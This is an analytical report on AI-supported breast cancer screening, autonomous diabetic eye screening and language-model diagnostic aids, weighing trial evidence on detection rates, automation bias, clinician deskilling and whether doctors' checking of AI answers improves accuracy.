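### More cancers found with fewer readings

In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI (338 among 53,043) and 5.0 per 1,000 without it (262 among 52,872), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. With AI, they needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 needed without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising many more false alarms.

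The trial's main measure was interval cancers (those found between screenings), which tend to be aggressive. If single readers were overlooking dangerous tumours, interval cancers should have become more common. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial's plan allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI narrowly met that limit, but it is unclear whether it prevented any interval cancers.

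Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, but part of the rise may come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Adding the cancers found at screening brings the totals to 420 and 355, although two randomly chosen groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening or later, but some might have been harmless, and finding those raises sensitivity without benefiting anyone.

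MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Radiologists also did not find more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to spread, which is reassuring. The next round of screening, two years later, would be a better test, because fewer cancers should be left to find if the AI really finds them early.

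All the reading took place at one centre with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. So the trial shows what AI can do for radiologists who had already learned to read mammograms without it.

### What the radiologists still practised

Nobody tested these radiologists' unaided skill before and after the trial, or years later. The comparison group is a rough substitute, because the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which. Lång and colleagues planned the trial expecting double reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the programme's existing rate, and it found 5.0. If using AI in some sessions had made the radiologists much worse at reading without it in others, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the rate should have dropped.

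This is mildly reassuring about deskilling, but the confidence interval (4.4 to 5.6) is compatible with a loss of about a tenth, and one of the two readers could have made up for the other's carelessness. The radiologists also kept reading without AI in about half their sessions, which they would stop doing once a programme switched completely to AI.

AI also changed the mix of cases that radiologists read. Leaving consensus meetings aside, the interim figures imply that 452 of the 46,345 readings with AI were of mammograms with a detected cancer, compared with 406 of the 83,231 readings without it, so cancers were about twice as common in the readings with AI. Radiologists working with AI had plenty of practice at recognising cancer, much as laboratory technologists still see plenty of abnormal blood.

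Readers had less practice at finding cancers that nobody had warned them about. Of the cancers found with AI, 85% were in examinations with the top risk score, and the reader knew the score. Someone who read only examinations that scored 1 to 7, at a typical 50 an hour, would find about one cancer every 100 hours. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more cancers as cancers become rarer. The single reader in the low-risk group may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the same person in ordinary screening.

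As with cervical slides, fewer readings can keep fewer people in practice. The English programme requires readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, according to *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*. With double reading, a centre that screens 50,000 women a year has enough readings for 20 readers to meet that minimum. If AI reduced readings by as much as it did in MASAI, the centre would have enough for 11.

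Beginners could lose even more. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so beginners could not read the 92% of the AI group's examinations that had a single reader. This hardly mattered in the trial because 15 of the 16 radiologists qualified. A programme that kept the rule would have to teach beginners mainly on high-risk examinations, or pay for second readings to train them. Lång and colleagues say the qualification for single reading will probably need revision, but a lower threshold would leave less experienced radiologists working without a colleague's check.

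### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a woman's follow-up care. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

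| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had over 15 years' experience on average, gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but were still wrong more than half the time. Thomas Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that it was surprising to see the very experienced group affected at all.

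We can infer little about ordinary screening from the size of the effect. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and the most experienced group had only five people. Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories may differ only in how soon the woman should come back.

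The high error rate could also make the problem look smaller than it is. Radiologists who see a bad suggestion every few minutes may well become suspicious of the AI, but they would have much less reason to question its next answer if they had seen it get thousands of examinations right.

Experts did better in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of those scans as clear, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as clear both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but like the results from Dratsch and colleagues, they suggest that people with more expertise are harder to mislead.

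Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI. Double reading in Skåne already carries the risk that one radiologist's mistake will mislead another, because the second sees the first one's verdict. An AI may be no more persuasive than a colleague, but a faulty program can mislead all its users at once.

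### Cancers that the AI does not mark

When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has nothing on the screen to question, as they would with a wrong suggestion. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this in *Automation bias in action* (2026), using a commercial system and ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

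With the AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. The readers did better on the false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of these healthy women with the AI, up from 21% without it.

Taib and colleagues think that readers searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing in the right place. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, they point to the eye-tracking, which recorded 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the large fall in sensitivity. The readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain why they missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women. Under either explanation, the women with missed cancers would have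 received a normal result.

Cancers that the AI missed made up almost a quarter of the test, a far larger share than in practice, and the readers had little experience with AI. The effect could fade as they learn the AI's weaknesses or grow as they come to trust it. AI can also improve overall performance in this kind of test. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammograms more accurately with AI than without.

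Missing these cancers, like the lapse of attention suspected in Poland, is not deskilling, since Taib's readers had found most of them unaided six weeks earlier. This is a problem for the retained-expertise view because, although practice may be necessary for catching the AI's errors, readers with years of unaided practice still missed many of them.

Changing when readers see the AI's answer might do more. In MASAI, radiologists looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, though they already knew its risk score. Lång and colleagues mention another option, revealing the AI's findings only at the consensus meeting. They also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

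### When less alert readers still find more cancers

MASAI's good results and the poor results on cancers the AI misses can both be right, because the AI may help readers find many more cancers than it causes them to miss. Suppose 100 women with breast cancer attend screening. Without AI, the programme finds 74 of them, as in MASAI's comparison group. Assume that with AI, readers find 90% of the cancers it marks. The table shows how the total they find depends on how many cancers the AI marks and how alert the readers are to the rest.

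| Share of unmarked cancers that readers find | AI marks 80 of 100 | AI marks 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% (Taib's readers without AI) | 86 | 82 |
| 39% (Taib's readers with AI) | 80 | 70 |
| None | 72 | 54 |

If the AI marks 80 cancers, the programme finds more cancers than the old total of 74 even when readers' alertness drops to 39%, which favours the reallocation view. But the drop still leaves six women undiagnosed, which is a good reason to prevent it.

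The right-hand column gives a better reason to retain expertise. An AI that marks only 60 cancers still helps alert readers, who find 82. Less alert readers find only 70, which is worse than having no AI. These figures combine results from very different studies and are only an illustration, but they show why a programme needs alert readers most when the AI has got worse without anyone noticing.

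That could happen after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook such a change. Clauser advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases. Such testing is likely to work better than relying on readers to notice, because one reader sees too few cancers to tell a worse AI from a run of bad luck.

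Better software won't necessarily close the gap either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

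### AI as the second reader or the only one

England is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader, a simpler arrangement than Sweden's. If the first reader doesn't see the AI's answer, someone still reads every mammogram unaided, which is a clear advantage for maintaining skill. Automation bias can then affect only the cases where the first reader and the AI disagree and another reader has to arbitrate.

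*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two English centres to test AI in place of the second reader. After arbitration, one human reader plus AI was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. The arbitrators used their expertise to reject many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled correct AI recalls of some women who later developed interval cancers. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so arbitrators may get better at telling false alarms from correct recalls.

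The human reader looks less essential in a related study of 115,973 past screenings. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54, according to Imperial College London. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD (a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04).

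Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, used AI as the only reader for low-risk mammograms, about two-thirds of the total, and radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%. According to MASAI's interim figures, if radiologists had skipped every examination that scored 1 to 7, they would have had three-quarters fewer to read but would have missed six of the 244 cancers they found. Radiologists would also have to check a random sample of the cleared mammograms, as cervical-screening laboratories do with slides.

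As of 2026, no national programme appears to use AI as the only reader. AI is replacing the second reader in parts of Europe, but the educational website DenseBreast-info says that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Many Swedish regions have started introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the breast screening programme.

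That advice may change after a trial called EDITH. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has begun recruiting. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its stated purpose is to see whether AI can improve early detection. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

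There seems to be no public plan to measure how AI affects readers' own skill, although England could do so cheaply. As *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes, its readers already have to take part in PERFORMS, a quality check in which everyone reads the same 60 cases. The screening programme could test readers without AI before and after their centres adopt it, and compare their scores with those of readers at centres that have not adopted it. The test cases would need to include cancers that the AI misses, because readers would have to find those themselves.

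## Diabetic eye screening without a clinician reading the images

Screening for diabetic eye disease takes reallocation further than any other diagnostic AI in clinical use. In some American clinics, patients get a result before any clinician has looked at their photographs, and in Scotland software has cleared the simplest cases since 2012. These systems are autonomous diagnostic AI, because staff act on the result without a clinician reading the case first. National breast-screening programmes still leave the final decision on every mammogram to radiologists.

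Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, usually causes no symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best. People with diabetes therefore need an eye examination every year or two, and most turn out not to need treatment.

### From photograph to referral

An American company developed IDx-DR, the first autonomous system, for use in ordinary doctors' surgeries. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes the examination, in which a staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the point of sharpest vision and once on the optic nerve. One program checks the quality of the pictures within seconds and prompts the staff member to retake any that are too poor. If several attempts fail, the staff member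 can use drops to widen the pupil.

A second program then looks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines what it finds into a single result. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and asks those with a negative result to come back in 12 months. The specialist will find any false alarms, but nobody rechecks the negative results.

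Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten American primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the pictures after four hours' training. Expert photographers also took wider pictures of the same eyes, which specialists at a reading centre graded. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software identified 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The software identified all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and may bleed.

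The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system that year. The system missed one case in eight, but Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom had ties to the maker, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they show only that ophthalmologists also missed many cases.

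### Systems and programmes in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems are easier for clinics to use. AEYE-DS, for example, needs one photograph of each eye and seldom needs pupil-dilating drops. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 92–93% and a specificity of 89–94% in three studies. Several of these researchers work for the system's maker. Few participants had the disease, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

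Results from routine care vary more. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* gives figures for a Thai national programme with 7,651 patients, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* gives them for IDx-DR in Dutch diabetes care. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 patients whom doctors screened with the DAIRET program in 2025.

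| System and setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, American trial | 87% | 91% |
| IDx-DR, Dutch patients, European grading scale | 91% | 84% |
| IDx-DR, same Dutch patients, international grading scale | 68% | 86% |
| AEYE-DS, largest of its three studies | 93% | 91% |
| Thai programme, vision-threatening disease only | 91% | 95% |
| DAIRET, routine diabetes care | 100% | 76% |

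DAIRET detected all 25 patients who needed referral, but with so few patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. In the Dutch rows, the patients and software were the same, but sensitivity dropped from 91% to 68% when the specialists whose grades served as the correct answers used a different scale. A claim that a system is reliable enough therefore means little unless it defines which patients the system should refer.

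The largest comparison with human graders tested eight automated systems on about 203,000 screening visits in north-east London. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) concludes that the systems could safely sort cases for human graders. The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), reports that only three of the eight matched human graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral, including across age and ethnic groups, and that these three raised more false alarms. The other five were less sensitive. A health service therefore has to approve each product on its own results.

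The review recommends trying the best systems in NHS clinics. But in May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirmed that the committee did not yet recommend automated grading. The consultation closed on 3 August, and the committee seems to have made no new recommendation since.

Scotland had already adopted older software. According to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*, its autograder clears about 40% of patients, who return in a year or two. Human graders review the rest in up to three stages. The English review found the autograder less sensitive than people at detecting retinopathy of any severity, although that includes mild damage that needs no treatment. Portugal also uses automated grading for the first reading.

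In the United States, autonomous screening is still unusual. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the first two authorised systems account for less than 0.1% of screenings, while *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the IDx-DR maker's claim that the device is in more than 1,000 clinics. The first figure comes from a competitor and the second from the seller, but both could be right if most of those clinics rarely use the device.

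### What stands in for the clinician

Several safeguards take the place of a clinician's reading, starting with limits on which patients the software may be used for. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The AEYE-DS studies also excluded people with blurred vision or floaters. Patients with symptoms should go straight to a specialist. If clinic staff follow this rule, many of the most unusual cases never reach the software.

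Each system also had to meet sensitivity and specificity thresholds set in advance. The thresholds for IDx-DR were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and its maker could not change the software once the trial had begun. IDx-DR exceeded both, although the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. AEYE-DS, the newer product, had thresholds of 82% and 87%, so it was allowed to miss a larger share of disease cases but had to raise fewer false alarms.

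A threshold of this kind is acceptable partly because retinopathy usually worsens slowly. If the software misses a patient's moderate damage this year, it may detect it next year, and it rarely missed advanced disease. But repeat screening only helps patients who come back, and it doesn't correct systematic errors, because the same software will probably make the same mistake on the same eye every year.

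The software also protects patients by rejecting poor photographs. In the IDx-DR trial it rejected the pictures of 33 people, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic must treat "unreadable" as a reason for referral. Checking pictures immediately is better than sending them away to be read. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that about a quarter of examinations were inadequate in an American network that used remote human readers. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* that poor images are still a problem for AI too.

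Monitoring after approval is harder. A clinic can easily see whether the software has begun to reject more pictures or refer more people, but finding missed cases requires skilled people to re-read some of the pictures graded normal, as with blood counts. In England, a second grader already re-reads a random 10% of the photographs that the first grader called normal. The proposal for AI would keep this check, and the evidence review suggests enlarging it at first. The review also recommends continued monitoring because makers regularly update their software.

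The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This gives the company a financial reason to keep the system accurate. But patients can make a claim only after learning that the software missed something, and the company may not be liable for missing a disease it never said the software could detect.

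### Whether graders lose their sense of what is normal

If software clears the healthy eyes, the graders who handle referrals may forget how much healthy eyes vary. They might then mistake harmless variations for disease, or miss subtle changes because they are used to severe ones. This would also make them poor at checking the images the software cleared.

No study seems to have measured such a loss of skill. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (Nam, Ly and colleagues, 2026), five of the 37 people interviewed in Australia named over-reliance as a barrier, including three of the ten healthcare leaders. Leaders worried that it would lead to deskilling. These were opinions from 2022 and 2023, mostly from people who were not describing autonomous screening. The UK evidence review lists AI's effect on the next grader's behaviour among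 the things an NHS trial should examine.

Specialists might still see plenty of normal eyes because, as with blood smears, the software flags many normal cases by mistake. DAIRET flagged 271 people, about 160 of whom had no retinopathy. In the largest AEYE-DS study, two in five positive results were false alarms. But the normal eyes that get flagged are the ones that look most like diseased eyes, so they may give specialists a distorted idea of normal eyes in general. Better software will also flag fewer of them.

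Researchers could look for a loss of skill by comparing graders in Scotland and England, because Scottish graders have worked behind an autograder for more than a decade and English graders have not. Public Health England's *Diabetic eye screening* describes a scheme in which each English grader assesses 200 sets of test images a year. If Scottish graders took the same test, researchers could compare how often each group called a healthy eye diseased. Differences in training and camera technique would also affect the results, but a large loss of skill should still be visible. Regular tests might also help to prevent such a loss if they included enough ordinary eyes.

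### Tumours and other unexpected findings

Autonomous eye screening also tests the retained-expertise view's argument about rare cases. A woman of sixty with diabetes might have healthy blood vessels and a small melanoma at the back of one eye. A human grader might notice the melanoma, a smooth dark patch, but the software looks for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. She would probably get a negative result and another appointment in a year, when the same thing may happen again. She would reach a specialist only if the tumour spoiled the image or produced something that resembled retinopathy.

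Even a well-practised expert in eye tumours could not help the patient, because no expert sees the photograph. Keeping the diagnostic skill helps with rare cases only if someone who has it also looks at the images.

Melanoma of the eye is very rare. *Choroidal naevi* (Gould, 2023) cites figures from the eye-cancer specialist Bertil Damato that about six people per million in the UK develop one each year, while about 6% of people have a naevus, a usually harmless mole in the same layer of the eye. That is about 10,000 people with a naevus for every melanoma that develops in a year, and a small melanoma can look exactly like a naevus. Software that flagged every dark patch would send eye clinics more patients than they could handle. *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions* describes an algorithm for telling the two apart, which a screening programme could in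 principle run on the photographs it already takes.

People miss uveal melanomas too. *Does ocular treatment of uveal melanoma influence survival?* reports that about 30% of British patients have no symptoms when a routine examination reveals the tumour, but that about 20% of those with symptoms say somebody missed it at first.

Diabetic screening does find some melanomas early. Researchers compared 132 patients referred by the national diabetic screening service with 608 who came by other routes. The screened patients had thinner tumours, averaging 3.4 mm rather than 5.4 mm, and 8% of these patients died from the cancer's spread, compared with 16% of the others. Part of this gap may not be a benefit of screening, because earlier diagnosis lengthens the time that patients are known to be ill even if treatment achieves nothing. If the whole gap were a benefit of screening, and graders could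 see every new melanoma, human reading would prevent about one death for every two million people screened each year.

More common diseases are a bigger concern. In the American statewide network, human readers noted something unrelated to diabetes in 11.5% of adequate examinations. They suspected macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, in 5.0% and saw signs of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, in 2.5%. *Ocular biomarkers* reports much higher rates in some programmes, largely because their graders also recorded the effects of high blood pressure and small deposits that may never affect sight.

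The software catches some of these patients by accident, either because they also have retinopathy or because it mistakes one disease for another. In the IDx-DR trial, it referred 5 of the 11 people with an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. It also referred 13 of the 26 with deposits or wasting in the retina, which can indicate macular degeneration. The other 19 people across the two groups would not have been referred. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of those with an enlarged hollow have some form of glaucoma.

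### People who would otherwise go unexamined

Supporters of autonomous screening reply that a finding missed by the AI matters only if someone would otherwise have examined the patient's eyes. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. In the randomised ACCESS trial, every young patient in the AI group had an eye examination during a diabetes appointment, while 22% of those given a conventional referral and education completed one. Among patients with abnormal results, 64% in the AI group then saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the other group.

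Faster results also help where people already attend screening. In Rwanda, immediate AI-supported results raised attendance at referral appointments from 39.6% to 51.5%. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a larger effect in a newer trial. The trial involved 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, according to 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), a Chinese news report. Of the people who needed referral, 35.9% saw an eye specialist within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after ordinary screening.

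AI explains only part of these improvements. In Tanzania, the result was ready at once, so staff could advise patients face to face, while patients in the other group often waited weeks for a phone call. A human grader who replied within minutes might have done as well. In ACCESS, putting a camera in the diabetes clinic removed the need for a separate appointment, which would have helped even if a person had read the images. But immediate human reading is expensive, and many places have nobody to do it.

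### An example with 100,000 people

Suppose clinics screen 100,000 people with autonomous AI. Without the AI, a person would have read the photographs of 70,000 of them, and the other 30,000 would have had no examination. Assume that other eye diseases are as common as in the American statewide network, and that the AI refers the same share of them by accident as IDx-DR did. In that network, 7.1% of people with adequate photographs had moderate or worse retinopathy, and 1.0% had the proliferative form. Assume also that the AI finds 87.2% of moderate or worse cases, all proliferative cases, and as much retinopathy among the 70,000 as human readers would.

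| Finding | Missed among the 70,000 | Found among the 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | no change | 1,860 |
| Of these, proliferative | no change | 300 |
| Signs of glaucoma | 950 | 340 |
| Suspected macular degeneration | 1,750 | 750 |
| New melanoma | fewer than 1 | close to 0 |

Even if people with diabetes had several times the usual risk of melanoma, the programme would lose one or two early melanoma diagnoses and detect 300 more cases of proliferative retinopathy. On these numbers, the chance of finding a melanoma is a poor reason to keep a clinician reading every photograph.

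Glaucoma and macular degeneration are a better reason. If a third of the people with signs of glaucoma have the disease, the 70,000 lose about 320 diagnoses and the 30,000 gain about 110. If a glaucoma diagnosis counts the same as a case of retinopathy, patients benefit overall as long as newcomers make up at least one in fifteen of those screened. If every suspicion of glaucoma or macular degeneration counts as much as a case of retinopathy, newcomers must make up more than a quarter for patients to benefit.

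The result also depends on how well the AI finds retinopathy. For each percentage point its sensitivity falls below the human readers', it would miss about 50 more cases among the 70,000. A referral helps only those who go to the appointment. At the ACCESS rate of 64%, about 1,190 of the 1,860 people with newly found retinopathy would see a specialist. At the Tanzanian rate, only about 670 would see one within eight weeks.

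The balance would be much less favourable in England. The national programme already photographs everyone who attends, and most of the AI systems under consideration would replace the first grader without making appointments easier to reach. Uptake was 67.9% in 2020–21, during the pandemic, but AI grading would not help people who don't attend, because they have no photographs to grade. If AI brought in no new patients, the American rates imply that among 100,000 people it would miss about 1,360 with signs of glaucoma and 2,500 with suspected macular degeneration. The random 10% check would find only about a tenth of them.

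A programme could use the graders' time it saves towards a remedy. It could train its software to recognise the more common diseases, or have a person read everyone's photographs every third or fourth year. Glaucoma and macular degeneration often develop slowly enough for a periodic reading to help, and graders would keep seeing ordinary eyes. Periodic readings would be less suitable for melanoma, which is more likely to progress dangerously between them.

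## Language models that diagnose better than the doctors checking them

Nobody rechecks a negative result in autonomous eye screening, but doctors usually supervise language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The doctor enters a patient's history, examination findings and test results, and the model returns a list of possible diseases with reasons for each. The doctor can accept, change or ignore the list. This supervision protects patients only if doctors can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and several trials suggest that they often can't.

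### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started much of this debate. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases describing real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. The other half had only the usual sources. For each case, the doctors proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested what to do next.

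Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% for doctors without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

Some of the gap may come from the trial's design. The model's score rests on only 18 answers (three attempts at each case), and its true lead over doctors without AI could be from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined the model's instructions in advance, whereas more than half of the doctors in the GPT-4 group used such models less than once a month. The marking also gave credit for the findings listed under each diagnosis, which a model can write out more easily than a doctor with about nine minutes per case.

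A year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 other doctors on the same six cases with the same marking. This time the model had instructions to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and comment on both. Doctors scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional sources. Better-designed software therefore recovered much of the accuracy that doctors in the earlier trial had lost. But the AI alone still scored about 90%, so there was no sign that the doctors added anything to it.

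### Newer models and real patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Harvard and its teaching hospitals, tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model scored 97% on the six cases from Goh's trial. The researchers then tested the finished version, o1, on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. o1 and two experienced doctors each listed likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists and could almost never tell which came from a machine.

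| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was greatest when patients first arrived, which is when doctors know least and may have to act fastest. But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time. The doctors worked from written records and could not look at the patient. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. Catching those diagnoses matters more for safety than the average score does.

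Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with the model, but another trial did so with its successor, GPT-5. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

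So doctors now gain a good deal from using the best models, but they still do worse than the models alone. This pattern is common but not universal. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of this kind and found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

Nearly all of these trials use written cases. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes one of the first to follow real patients. The tool improved clinicians' decisions, but patients' short-term outcomes did not differ significantly. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the diagnosis, so a trial would have to be very large or very long to detect a benefit.

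### When checking does more harm than good

Suppose the AI gives a wrong diagnosis in a share e of cases. The doctor replaces a share c of those wrong answers with the right one, but also wrongly overrides a share w of the AI's right answers. An override here means that the doctor's answer replaces the AI's. Checking adds e·c to the share of correct diagnoses and takes away (1 − e)·w, so it helps only if

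e·c > (1 − e)·w

If an AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, a doctor who corrects 40% of them fixes 32 diagnoses. But if the same doctor also overrides 5% of the AI's 920 correct diagnoses, 46 patients get a wrong diagnosis, which leaves 14 more errors than the AI would have made alone. To avoid adding errors overall, the doctor could override no more than about 3.5% of the correct diagnoses.

The limit gets tighter as the AI improves. If it makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, correcting 40% of them rescues four patients, so w must be below about 0.4%. The doctor would have to be 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one, compared with 11.5 times when the AI made 80 errors.

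These figures are invented, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate real ones. The 46 doctors in the study worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a language model called CORA, along with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

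The published counts imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5%. The doctors reached the right answer on 31 of the 92 occasions when CORA was wrong, so c was 34%. They gave a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 occasions when it was right, so w was about 10%. To be at least as accurate as CORA alone, they needed to keep w to 4.8% or less. They improved greatly with CORA's help but would have done better still if they had copied every answer.

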